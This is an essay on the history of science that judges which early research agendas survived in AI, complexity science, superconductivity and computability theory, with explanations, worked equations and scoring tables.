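Dreyfus attacked the symbolic programme while it was still on the rise. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired him through his brother to evaluate its AI research, which Newell and Simon led, and that he decided the two were on the wrong track. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus noted that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves in 1960. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, with similarly poor results. He thought each area had followed the same course of early success, confident predictions and then stagnation, and he compared AI researchers to alchemists.

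Dreyfus's main argument was about relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but may also notice that it is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and a program that skipped some would occasionally miss the decisive fact. He concluded that digital computers could not handle everyday situations and that a different kind of machine would be needed.

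Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* reproduces a hostile reply in which Papert set out to show that Dreyfus's errors were more than occasional. Some of those errors were serious. A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and neural networks that run on digital computers now translate well and cope with ambiguity. Dreyfus had assumed that a program could use only facts spelled out for it, but he was largely right about programs that do work that way. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, conceded that the history Dreyfus and his brother told was "approximately correct as far as it goes".

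In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. His survey appeared with several replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If each chess position has 30 legal moves, there are 729 million possible sequences of six moves and about 656 billion of eight.

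Lighthill approved of AI as advanced automation and as a way to model the brain, but thought that the general-purpose work between the two, which he called "building robots", was failing. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that this middle category was basic research with its own clear aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers. Still, Lighthill's report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

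Lighthill also predicted that within 25 years AI would split into separate specialities. This looked right by the early 1990s, when symbolic AI was so weak that the term "artificial intelligence" had almost disappeared from research. But the later success of neural networks in vision, speech, language and games brought the specialities back together.

### Expert systems

Lighthill had noticed that programs did well only when they contained a lot of detailed human knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from measurements of their fragments. Edward Feigenbaum, one of its creators, had told Newell and Simon in 1967 that chess and logic were "toy problems".

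DENDRAL was the first of the expert systems, which became the main form of symbolic AI in the 1980s. Programmers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules, such as "if the patient has a fever, search for an infection". A separate part of the program, the inference engine, decided which rules to apply and in what order. MYCIN diagnosed blood infections with about 600 rules, and XCON helped a computer manufacturer's customers choose compatible parts. Because experts were often unsure, many systems attached probabilities to their rules.

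Large companies set up AI departments, and investors backed new firms. The market collapsed at the end of the decade. The systems were complicated, worked only in narrow areas, and often required expensive specialised computers just as personal computers were becoming cheap. Cardon and colleagues say that everyone in AI admired Cyc, a huge attempt to write down common sense, but no one used it.

### The return of neural networks

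In 1986 a group including David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton published two volumes on neural networks called *Parallel Distributed Processing*. The group chose this title partly because "connectionism", the usual name for the approach, had a bad reputation. Its members popularised backpropagation, which, unlike Rosenblatt's rule, could train hidden layers. Paul Werbos had proposed much the same method in a 1974 thesis that few people noticed.

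Backpropagation replaces each unit's sudden threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the output. It then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. For a weight w that feeds a hidden unit h, which in turn affects the output y, the chain rule of calculus gives

∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w

where E is the error. If the three factors are 0.4, 0.5 and 1, then raising the weight a little increases the error by 0.2 times as much. The method therefore lowers the weight, perhaps by a tenth of that figure, or 0.02. It starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, reusing each result, so that one pass covers every weight in the network.

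Progress was slow until researchers had enough data and computing power. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a contest to sort images into 1,000 categories, using a network they had trained on 1.2 million labelled examples. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the network's error rate was about 17%, while the next three teams all had about 27%. The researcher also recalled Yann LeCun, who had developed similar networks in the 1980s, saying that the networks were still essentially the same as they had been then.

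Cardon and colleagues also measured the relative influence of the two schools. They searched a large database of scientific publications for terms such as "expert system" and "theorem prover", and found 65,522 symbolic papers. Searches for terms such as "perceptron" and "backprop" found 106,278 connectionist papers. For each period, they compared how many of its publications each set of papers cited. Connectionist work had more influence at first, symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work has led since.

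The general pattern fits the other evidence, but the exact dates depend on the search terms. "Deep learning", for instance, is a recent name that became popular because neural networks were succeeding. The method also assumes two distinct schools, but a program that combines a neural network with tree search belongs to both.

Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building human knowledge into AI programs helps for a while, but that general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Lighthill had concluded nearly the opposite from the field's first 25 years, that programs need detailed knowledge to succeed. Both may have been right about their own periods, because computing power was scarce in 1972 and became much cheaper afterwards. However, Sutton chose his four examples to support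 his argument, and modern vision networks still have some useful built-in assumptions about images.

### What remains of symbolic AI

Sutton names learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computing power. Search was central to the Logic Theorist and to early chess programs, so his lesson only partly counts against the symbolic school. In the strongest Go programs, a neural network suggests promising moves and a search examines where they lead. The network plays the role that heuristics played in Newell and Simon's programs, but it learns from practice.

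Formal proof has also come back. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that settles half of a famous problem in mathematical physics. A computer checked the proof. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, which is also the definition of proof used in the Logic Theorist. The checker can be trusted because it is entirely symbolic, however the AI system found the proof. This technology descends partly from early AI, since Robin Milner developed an influential proof checker at McCarthy's Stanford laboratory in 1972, but it owes at least as much to mathematical logic.

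Symbolic AI did not survive as a theory of intelligence, though. Newell and Simon said their hypothesis was about how an intelligent machine is organised, not just about the general powers of computers. Neural networks therefore do not confirm it merely by running on digital computers, which are physical symbol systems. Most of what a neural network has learned is spread across millions or billions of weights, few of which stand for anything in particular. Symbolic AI survived in part, because researchers kept its search methods but dropped its central claim.

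The scores below could change. In 1985 nearly everyone in AI would have scored symbolic reasoning as a core survivor and neural networks as a failure. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) suggests that scale may work only on certain kinds of problem, and that finding where it stops working may produce "a new and different Bitter Lesson". If so, some of these scores will prove premature, as a 1750 verdict on Du Fay's two electric fluids would have.

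### Scoring the topics

Three of the seven Dartmouth topics survived as core topics and four survived in part. None disappeared, mostly because the proposal named problems instead of answers. Language, for example, would probably have remained a topic whatever happened. It counts as a partial survival because language models reason by producing words, much as the proposers speculated, but learn to do so from data instead of following rules that someone wrote.

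Two other scores are generous. The theory of the size of a calculation grew into computational complexity theory, which is standard in computer science but matters less in everyday AI work. Without it, the core survivors would fall to two in seven. Self-improvement gets full credit because learning from practice is now routine and AI systems help program their successors, though they do not yet improve themselves without people.

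The Dartmouth list also has no entry for symbolic problem solving, which dominated the field for the next thirty years. The last three rows of the table add this and two other agendas missing from the list. With these included, the core survived in three of ten agendas. Expert systems are the only failure. Some business software still uses hand-written rules, but AI researchers no longer try to build intelligence by interviewing experts. If we count only the two schools in the citation study, the core survived in one.

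| Agenda | Date | Verdict at the time | Outcome | Descent or rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic computers, with programming as the main obstacle | 1955 | Dreyfus thought everyday tasks needed a different kind of machine | Survived in part; digital computers sufficed, but capacity mattered more than the proposers expected | Descent |
| Language as rules for manipulating words | 1955 | Machine translation had disappointed its funders by the mid-1960s | Survived in part | Mostly rediscovery |
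| Neuron nets (McCulloch, Pitts, Rosenblatt) | From 1943 | Minsky and Papert thought multilayer networks would be sterile; most AI funders gave up | Survived as core; revived | Descent |
| Size of a calculation | 1955 | Lighthill thought AI researchers had neglected the combinatorial explosion | Survived as core, mainly in theoretical computer science | Partly descent |
| Self-improvement (Samuel) | 1950s | Dreyfus was impressed by early game playing; Lighthill reported that learning was not considered useful for chess | Survived as core | Descent, through learning by self-play |
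| Abstractions | 1955 | Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion limited the available methods | Survived in part; networks form abstractions, but nobody classified them first | Descent, through neural networks |
| Randomness and creativity | 1955 | Dreyfus thought randomness would not help outside well-defined games | Survived in part, as random sampling | Mostly rediscovery |
| Symbolic problem solving (Newell, Shaw, Simon) | From 1956 | Led the field until about 1990; Dreyfus compared it to alchemy | Survived in part, as search and formal methods | Descent |
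| Theory of induction (Solomonoff) | 1960s | Little used in practice, because nobody can compute it | Survived in part, as a theoretical ideal | Descent in theory, rediscovery in practice |
| Expert systems (Feigenbaum) | 1965 to about 1990 | Lighthill praised DENDRAL; companies invested heavily | Did not survive | None |

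## What became of the early programmes in complexity science?

Complexity science is the study of systems such as ant colonies, brains and economies, in which many fairly simple parts interact without central control and produce complicated behaviour. The mathematician Warren Weaver outlined the subject in 1948. Physicists could describe a few bodies with exact equations and vast numbers of gas molecules with averages, but societies and living things fall between these two cases, and he thought they needed new methods. Almost eighty years later, researchers have no agreed theory of such systems.

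The early programmes in complexity science left a contemporary list of topics. In October and November 1984 the Santa Fe Institute, a new research centre in New Mexico, held two founding workshops. Pines writes in *An Institution without Fiefdoms* that the resulting book, SFI Press' *Emerging Syntheses in Science*, contains most of the talks. Its contents page lists 21 scientific chapters, on subjects as far apart as disordered magnets, archaeology, war and visual hallucinations. No chapter title mentions the edge of chaos, self-organised criticality or scale-free networks, which later became three of the field's best-known ideas. The list predates all three, whereas Delage's survey of heredity missed work that already existed.

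### Three earlier attempts at a general science

Cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener and others founded in the 1940s, explained purposeful behaviour by feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with a target and corrects the difference. In an interview by Middlebrooks (2025), *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity science*, Krakauer, the Santa Fe Institute's president, says that cybernetics turned into control theory, a branch of engineering. He thinks Wiener overemphasised feedback and neglected adaptation and computation. General systems theory, which sought laws common to all organised wholes, had a similar fate. Krakauer says that large organisations now use it to build aircraft.

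Catastrophe theory, which the French mathematician René Thom developed in the 1960s, describes how gradual changes can cause sudden jumps. In one standard case, a system settles at a low point of the curve

V(x) = x⁴ + ax² + bx

If a is −2 and b is near zero, the curve has two valleys. If the system starts in the right-hand valley and b slowly rises, that valley becomes shallower until it disappears at about 1.54 and the system jumps to the left. It jumps back only when b falls to about −1.54. Thom showed that, with up to four such controls, there are only seven basic kinds of jump. Enthusiasts applied the theory to prison riots and stock-market crashes. In the late 1970s other mathematicians objected that many of these applications had little data behind them, but the mathematics remains in use.

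### Computation at the edge of chaos

Christopher Langton, a computer scientist, studied cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, with a table that gives a cell's next state for every pattern of the cell and its neighbours. Langton described each table by λ, the share of its entries that are 1. When λ is near zero, activity soon dies out. As λ rises towards one half, the typical automaton first repeats itself, then produces long-lived complicated patterns, and finally becomes chaotic and looks random. Computation requires both storing and sending information, so Langton proposed that automata capable of complex computation are most likely to lie near the transition to chaos.

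Norman Packard tested this by breeding tables with a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps the best performers and produces new ones by recombining and mutating them. The task was to turn a row that started with more 1s into all 1s, and a row that started with more 0s into all 0s. The tables had 128 entries and at first covered all values of λ evenly. After 100 generations they clustered near 0.24 and 0.83, close to his estimates of where the transitions lie. He concluded that evolution tends to select rules at the edge of chaos.

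Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment 30 times, with 100 tables per run, but their tables clustered near λ values of 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up near the transitions. They gave a good reason why a successful table should have λ near one half, whether or not chaos has anything to do with it. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, but a table with λ well below one half turns too many cells to 0 and will destroy some majorities of 1s. A table that other researchers had designed by hand had a λ of exactly one half and did better than any of the evolved ones. Random mutation also pushes λ toward one half, since about 16 million times as many tables have a λ of one half as of one quarter.

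Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of Packard's settings, though small changes to their own made little difference. The symmetry argument shows that this task was a bad test of Langton's general idea, but they accepted that it does not refute the idea. Mitchell later complained that supporters responded to such criticism by changing their definition of the edge of chaos, which she called "a moving target".

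### Sandpiles and self-organised criticality

In 1987 the physicist Per Bak and two colleagues proposed a model of a sandpile on a grid. Grains drop onto random squares, and each square holds up to three. A square that reaches four grains topples, sending one to each of its four neighbours, and grains that cross the edge disappear. If a neighbour already had three, it topples too. One extra grain can therefore do nothing or start an avalanche across the whole grid.

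Over a wide range of sizes, the avalanches roughly follow a power law,

N(s) ∝ s^(−τ)

where N(s) is the number of avalanches of size s. If τ were 1, avalanches of 1,000 topplings would be a tenth as common as avalanches of 100, which would be a tenth as common as avalanches of 10. Physicists knew similar patterns from critical points, such as the one at which liquid water and steam become indistinguishable. Water gets there only at an exact temperature and pressure, but the sandpile needs no adjustment, because new grains build up a shallow pile and avalanches flatten a steep one. Bak called this self-organised criticality. He saw the same pattern in earthquakes, extinctions and share prices, and expected it to help turn economics and psychology into hard sciences.

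*From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995) reports that Sidney Nagel and others at the University of Chicago built a real sandpile, which alternated between standing still and collapsing in large avalanches. Bak replied that other experiments supported him. In 1996, physicists in Oslo found that piles of long rice grains behaved as he had predicted, but piles of rounder grains did not. Bak's model therefore describes only some piles, and which ones it describes depends on details, such as grain shape, that he had hoped would not matter.

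James Crutchfield objected more generally that "if a theory applies to everything, it may really apply to nothing." Horgan points out that intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies both follow a bell curve, yet nobody infers a common cause. A power law in earthquakes is similarly weak evidence that they work like sandpiles. Research continued, however. Mathematicians studied the sandpile model for its own sake, and *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (2015) cites a field theory of the subject that was still in preparation.

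### How common are scale-free networks?

In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert found power laws in three networks. In each, the share of nodes with k links fell roughly as k^(−γ), where γ is a constant. They called such networks scale-free and explained them by preferential attachment, in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. If three nodes have two, one and one links, a new node links to them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

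A short calculation shows why this gives a power law. Suppose one node arrives at each time step and adds m links. After t steps there are about mt links, each with two ends, so a node with k links gains new ones at a rate of

m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t)

At time t, a node that arrived at time t₀ has about m√(t/t₀) links. For example, when the network reaches 10,000 nodes, the hundredth node has ten times as many links as it started with. The share of nodes with more than k links is about (m/k)², which corresponds to γ = 3, so doubling k cuts the share to a quarter.

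Whether real networks follow a power law matters in practice, because in an infinite network with an exponent γ below 3, even a weakly contagious disease can reach a large share of the nodes. But a power law does not prove preferential attachment, since other mechanisms can produce one. Preferential attachment also predicts that the oldest nodes have the most links, but *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes an early dispute over websites, where this was not always so.

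For years researchers identified power laws mainly by plotting data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied statistical tests to 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. They tested the power law only on the best-connected nodes, where it fitted best, and compared it with four alternatives. Since one data set can yield several graphs, most of their grades of scale-free structure require only half of a data set's graphs to pass.

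| Grade of evidence | Main requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Not scale-free | Meets neither the super-weak nor the weakest standard | 49% |
| Super-weak | No alternative fits better, even if the power law fits badly | 46% |
| Weakest | The test does not reject a power law | 29% |
| Weak | The power law also covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | Also meets the super-weak standard, with γ between 2 and 3 | 10% |
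| Strongest | At least 90% of the graphs meet the strong standard | 4% |

The percentages overlap because a network that meets a strict standard also meets the looser ones. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of links follows a bell curve, fitted better than the power law in 48% of the data sets and worse in 12%.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, replied to the preprint that nobody should expect pure power laws in real data. Even preferential attachment does not produce one. In its simplest form, the share of nodes with k links is proportional to 1/[k(k+1)(k+2)], which approaches 1/k³ only when k is large. They allowed any distribution of the form

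P(k) = ℓ(k) × k^(−γ)

where ℓ(k) changes very slowly, as a logarithm does. By this definition, 49% of the undirected networks they examined were power-law. Among directed networks, where links can point in or out, the figure was 24% if both kinds had to qualify and 82% if one was enough. The wider definition is reasonable, but they conceded that no test on finite data can establish whether a network meets it, and that their cutoff of γ = 5 was arbitrary.

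Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019) tried another method in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*. They took random samples of a quarter, half and three-quarters of each network's nodes and checked whether the distributions matched after rescaling, as they should if the network has no characteristic scale. Many protein, computer and information networks passed, but transport and social networks often failed.

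Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks the two camps mean different things, since one asks about the network at hand and the other about what it would become if it grew forever. He suggests keeping both concepts. The measurements are also unsettled. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 sets of link counts from Broido and Clauset's collection. In about a tenth of them, two reasonable fitting methods put γ on opposite sides of 3, the boundary that matters for epidemics. *Capability centrality* (2026) still calls the question of power laws in real networks "currently quite controversial".

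Barabási and Albert's claim that very different networks share one pattern looks too strong, since even the favourable studies found whole classes of networks that don't fit it. It is still undecided whether a narrower version will last.

### Horgan's critique and the answers to it

Horgan wrote his 1995 article for *Scientific American* when the Santa Fe Institute was at the height of its fame. John Holland, one of its leading computer scientists, had said that general principles govern all complex adaptive systems and point to solutions for problems from trade to AIDS. But Horgan found doubters even among insiders. Jack Cowan, a founder of the institute, complained that modellers who noticed a resemblance between their program and something in nature would immediately treat the program as a decent model of it. The economist Herbert Simon predicted a "bust on the notion of unification".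 The biologist John Maynard Smith called artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike behaviour in computers, "a fact-free science". Researchers could not agree on what complexity is, and one had counted at least 31 definitions.

Zimmer (2007) recalls in *That Old Time Complexity* that the article almost brought many scientists to tears. The economist Brian Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration, though Holland's promises were his own. Melanie Mitchell told Horgan that she did not know what a unified theory would even mean. Later, in *An Interview with Melanie Mitchell* (Snodgrass, 2011), she listed a general mathematical theory as one of the field's goals, but said it was an open question whether one exists. She borrowed William James's description of early psychology and called complexity "the hope of a science". Critics expected it to fade as cybernetics had, but she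 was more optimistic. A reviewer at the Emerging Scholars Blog (2019) summed up her book's verdict as "still waiting for Carnot".

Krakauer expressed a similar view in 2025, telling Middlebrooks that the field was "right at the beginning" and felt like "a series of disconnected islands without bridges". He calls complexity science a new paradigm because it studies matter that has purposes, but it is not yet a paradigm in Kuhn's sense.

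Horgan has been right so far that complexity science would not produce a unified theory. His other main argument, that nobody can verify a computer model of an open natural system, is weaker, because weather forecasts are useful without such verification. In *Mitchell Feigenbaum and the End of Chaoplexity* (2024), he republished a passage from his 1996 book that called the whole enterprise "doomed". That goes further than the evidence, since physicists needed more than eighty years to get from Black's work on heat to Clausius's.

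### Undecided and absorbed programmes

Since the field has no consensus, the three newer programmes count as undecided. Scoring them as failures would repeat the mistake of anyone who wrote off neural networks in 1985. Krakauer says that scientists also dismissed autopoiesis, a 1970s theory of life as self-maintenance, as new age nonsense for decades, and that some are now taking it up. Particular claims can still fail while an agenda remains open, as Packard's did.

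An agenda can also survive without its field if another discipline absorbs it. The physicist Charles Bennett's talk at the 1984 workshops dealt partly with the energy cost of computing. Building on work by Rolf Landauer, he held that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The result is now a standard part of the physics of information, and it did not need a general theory of complexity. Landauer himself told Horgan that the "magic criterion" complexity researchers were looking for does not exist.

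Absorption may be especially common here because much of the field's output is methods. *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, an online dialogue, argues that shared methods define the field. Krakauer disagrees, and compares this to defining general relativity as differential geometry. But a biologist can borrow a method without accepting any theory of complexity. Mitchell mentions ecologists who adapted PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to find which species matter most in a food web.

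If another discipline absorbed an agenda, the relevant consensus is that discipline's. An agenda can also fail by this standard. For example, another workshop chapter was about solitons (waves that keep their shape) in biological molecules. Some physicists thought proteins might carry energy this way, but standard biochemistry does not rely on the idea.

Of the nine agendas below, two survived as core, three survived in part, one did not survive and three are undecided. These figures do not give a survival rate for complexity science, since all six settled scores come from other disciplines. Most of the 21 workshop chapters are also left out because their titles name a subject without making a claim. Once another field has absorbed an idea, its origin is harder to trace. Wiener's followers shaped control theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had analysed feedback in steam engines long before them.

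| Agenda | Date | Verdict at the time | Outcome | Descent or rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics (Wiener) | 1940s and 1950s | Ambitious; critics later saw mostly metaphors | Survived in part, absorbed into control theory | Partly descent |
| General systems theory | From the 1940s | Many scientists thought it strange | Survived in part, absorbed into systems engineering | Partly descent |
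| Catastrophe theory (Thom) | 1960s and 1970s | Popular at first; mathematicians attacked its applications | Survived in part, absorbed into mathematics | Descent |
| Spin glasses, or disordered magnets (Anderson) | From the 1970s | Physicists took it up quickly | Survived as core in statistical physics | Descent |
| Energy cost of computing (Landauer, Bennett) | From 1961 | Physicists disputed it for decades | Survived as core in the physics of information | Descent |
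| Solitons in biological molecules (Scott) | 1970s and 1980s | Interested theorists, but had little direct evidence | Did not survive in biochemistry | None |
| Edge of chaos (Langton, Packard) | From the late 1980s | Widely publicised; Mitchell and colleagues could not reproduce the main evidence | Undecided | Too early to say |
| Self-organised criticality (Bak) | From 1987 | Some saw it as the leading candidate for a unified theory; Nagel's sandpile did not fit it | Undecided | Too early to say |
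| Scale-free networks (Barabási, Albert) | From 1999 | Hugely influential, but disputed from early on | Undecided | Too early to say |

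## What do superconductivity and computability add?

Superconductivity and computability both have a settled consensus, which complexity science lacks, but they differ in how much of their early agendas survived. Physicists proposed at least a dozen mechanisms for superconductivity between 1911 and 1957, and only one survived as part of the field's core. Logicians proposed several definitions of computability, mostly in the 1930s, and nearly all are still in use.

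### Superconductivity before quantum mechanics

In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered that mercury loses all its electrical resistance a few degrees above absolute zero. Nobody could explain this for 46 years, until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published BCS theory. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (Schmalian, 2010) describes the attempts in between.

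The earliest theories of superconductivity were sketches, made when physicists could barely explain ordinary conduction. In 1915, J. J. Thomson suggested that chains of electric dipoles (pairs of opposite charges) carry the current. That same year, Frederick Lindemann proposed that the electrons form a lattice of their own. In 1921, Kamerlingh Onnes suggested that electrons slide along filaments without hitting any atoms.

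Albert Einstein's theory of 1922 was easier to test. He thought that electrons pass around closed chains of molecules, and that these chains depend on the chemistry of the metal. A current should then not be able to cross from one superconductor to another. Kamerlingh Onnes put lead in contact with tin, and the current crossed. Einstein reported the result in a postscript to his own paper. This was one of at least three experiments that he proposed, according to Sauer's *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919–1922*.

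### Failures within a paradigm

Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926 and soon used it to explain magnetism and ordinary metals. According to Hoddeson's *John Bardeen and the Theory of Superconductivity*, a major review in 1933 listed superconductivity as the only problem about solids that the theory had not yet solved. So for about thirty of the 46 years, physicists were working within a paradigm and still could not explain superconductivity.

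Felix Bloch and Lev Landau each took magnetism as their model. A magnet stays magnetised without outside help, so perhaps a superconductor in its lowest-energy state has a current. Landau wrote the energy in 1933 as

F(j) = F(0) + (a/2)j² + (b/4)j⁴

where j is the current, b is positive, and a changes sign at the temperature where superconductivity begins. Above that temperature a is positive, and the energy is lowest when there is no current. Below it a is negative, and the energy is lowest when j² = −a/b.

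Bloch then proved that this cannot happen. Suppose that N electrons of mass m have a total momentum P in their lowest-energy state. Giving each electron a small push p in the opposite direction changes the energy by

−pP/m + Np²/(2m)

The push does not change where the electrons are likely to be, so their electrical energy stays the same. If p is small enough, the first term outweighs the second and the total energy falls, so the original state did not have the lowest energy unless P was zero. This result refuted both Landau's theory and Bloch's own. Physicists also liked to repeat Bloch's joking second "theorem", that "every theory of superconductivity can be disproved".

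Niels Bohr and Ralph Kronig returned to the electron lattice in 1932 and suggested that it slides through the metal as one rigid body. Bloch criticised the idea, and Bohr withdrew his paper after a journal had accepted it. Kronig published anyway. Wolfgang Pauli had once talked him out of the correct idea that electrons spin, and Schmalian suspects that this made Kronig less willing to defer to experts. This time the critics were right, because a real electron lattice would get stuck.

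In 1933 Léon Brillouin proposed that superconducting currents are trapped in a higher-energy state by an energy barrier. The next year Cornelius Gorter and Hendrik Casimir found strong evidence that superconductivity is a true equilibrium, which ruled out his proposal.

In the most important experiment of the period, Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found in 1933 that a superconductor expels magnetic fields, even a field that was there before the metal cooled. A metal that merely had no resistance would keep such a field inside it, so any theory that explained only the missing resistance was inadequate.

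Werner Heisenberg nevertheless started from perfect conductivity in 1947. He thought that the repulsion between electrons makes some of them settle in particular places. He claimed that his theory also explained the expulsion of magnetic fields, but his derivation assumed that the field was initially zero. Max Born and Kai Chia Cheng argued in 1948 that forces from the metal's ions give the electrons a net momentum, apparently without realising that Bloch's theorem forbids this.

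Fritz London disagreed with all three. He showed that Heisenberg's theory could not produce superconductivity, and proposed that the quantum effect behind magnetism draws electrons towards similar momenta. That does not cause superconductivity in any superconductor known at the time, though physicists have discussed somewhat similar effects in liquid helium-3 and some newer materials.

### Theories that described superconductivity without explaining it

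Several theories from the same years lasted much better because they did not include a mechanism. Gorter and Casimir treated a superconductor as a mixture of two fluids, one normal and one frictionless. In 1935, the brothers Fritz and Heinz London looked for an equation that would reproduce Meissner and Ochsenfeld's result.

For a metal with no resistance, the standard laws of electromagnetism relate changes in the current to changes in the magnetic field. A field that is already present therefore stays. The Londons instead related the current itself to the field itself. In their theory, the field at a depth x inside the metal is

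B(x) = B₀e^(−x/λ)

where B₀ is the field at the surface and λ is a short distance that depends on the metal. At a depth of 3λ, only 5% of the field is left. The loss of resistance also follows from their theory. Fritz London added that a superconductor behaves like one enormous atom, with its electrons in a single shared quantum state.

In 1950 Landau and Vitaly Ginzburg reused the method from Landau's failed theory. They replaced the current with a quantity Ψ, which behaves like a quantum wave function for the whole metal. Just below the transition temperature T_c, when no magnetic field is present,

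|Ψ|² = a(T_c − T)/b

where a and b are now positive constants. Above T_c, Ψ is zero. Kadanoff (2013), in *Slippery Wave Functions*, explains that Lev Gor'kov later derived the Ginzburg–Landau equation from BCS theory, and found that the charge in it is twice that of an electron. Both this theory and the Londons' could be right whatever turned out to cause superconductivity, much as Fourier's equation for heat did not depend on what heat is.

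### What Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer built on

Bardeen's first attempt, in 1941, relied on small, regular distortions of the crystal lattice. His numbers were off by more than a factor of ten, and he published only an abstract. In May 1950 the experimenter Bernard Serin telephoned him to say that lighter isotopes of mercury become superconducting at higher temperatures. Isotopes have nearly the same chemistry, and a lower mass mainly makes the atoms vibrate faster, so vibrations of the lattice were probably involved.

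Herbert Fröhlich had predicted this isotope effect. He and Bardeen independently concluded that lattice vibrations make electrons attract each other. Roughly, a passing electron pulls nearby positive ions closer together, and the extra positive charge attracts a second electron. But neither could derive superconductivity from this attraction. In 1953 Fröhlich solved a one-dimensional version of the problem, but his solution turned out to describe a different effect in certain conductors.

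Richard Feynman thought that Fröhlich and Bardeen had the right model, and tried to solve it by adding a series of small corrections to the theory of a normal metal. This failed, and he correctly concluded that no such series would work. In BCS theory, the energy needed to break up a pair of electrons is proportional to

e^(−1/g)

where g is the strength of the attraction. If g is 0.2, this factor is only 0.0067. Near g = 0 the curve is so flat that a series in g, g² and g³ gives zero for every term, however far one continues it.

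Bardeen got from the Londons the conviction that a superconductor is a single quantum state extending across the metal. David Bohm and David Pines had developed a way to handle the repulsion between electrons, and Bardeen and Pines used it to show that the attraction can be stronger than the repulsion. In 1956 Cooper proved that two electrons with a net attraction would form a bound pair. Early in 1957 Schrieffer found a wave function for all the overlapping pairs at once, partly by following a method that Sin-itiro Tomonaga had used for nuclear particles.

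Charles Slichter and Charles Hebel soon tested the theory by measuring how fast atomic nuclei in aluminium return to equilibrium after a magnetic disturbance. As the metal became superconducting, the rate more than doubled before it fell. The two-fluid model had predicted only a fall, but BCS theory could explain the rise.

Kadanoff argues that Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer played down some useful earlier work. Richard Ogg in 1946, and later Max Schafroth and two colleagues, had proposed that electrons form pairs which collect in one quantum state, as helium atoms do in a superfluid. In footnotes to their main paper, Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer distinguish their picture from that of Schafroth's group but agree that the pairs must stay in step across the whole sample. Physicists now consider such a shared state essential to understanding why superconducting currents persist. Kadanoff noted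 in 2013 that nobody had an equivalent of BCS theory for the high-temperature superconductors discovered after it.

### Four definitions of computability

Logicians in the 1930s wanted to know which functions a person can calculate by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that someone could carry out with pencil and paper, without insight. The German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to find an effective method for deciding whether any formula of basic logic is provable. Proving that no such method exists required a precise definition of "effective method".

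An early candidate was primitive recursion, which builds each value of a function from the one before. Addition, for example, needs only two rules:

x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann showed that the primitive recursive functions were too narrow a candidate for the class of all computable functions. Multiplication repeats addition, taking powers repeats multiplication, and the sequence can be continued indefinitely. Ackermann described a function that moves along this sequence as its input grows. Anyone with enough time could calculate it, but it eventually grows faster than any primitive recursive function.

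**General recursive functions.** Kurt Gödel proposed a wider class in 1934, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. A function belongs to it if a set of equations determines each of its values by two mechanical rules: substitute a number for a variable, and replace an expression with a value already found. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) gives the example

φ(0) = 0, ψ(x) = φ(x) + 1, φ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1

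from which ψ(0) = 1, φ(1) = 2, ψ(1) = 3 and φ(2) = 4, so φ doubles its input.

Alonzo Church and his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser used the lambda calculus, a system in which everything is a function, including numbers. The number 2 is the function that applies any function f twice, giving f(f(x)), and adding one means applying f once more. All calculation is done by substituting expressions into one another.

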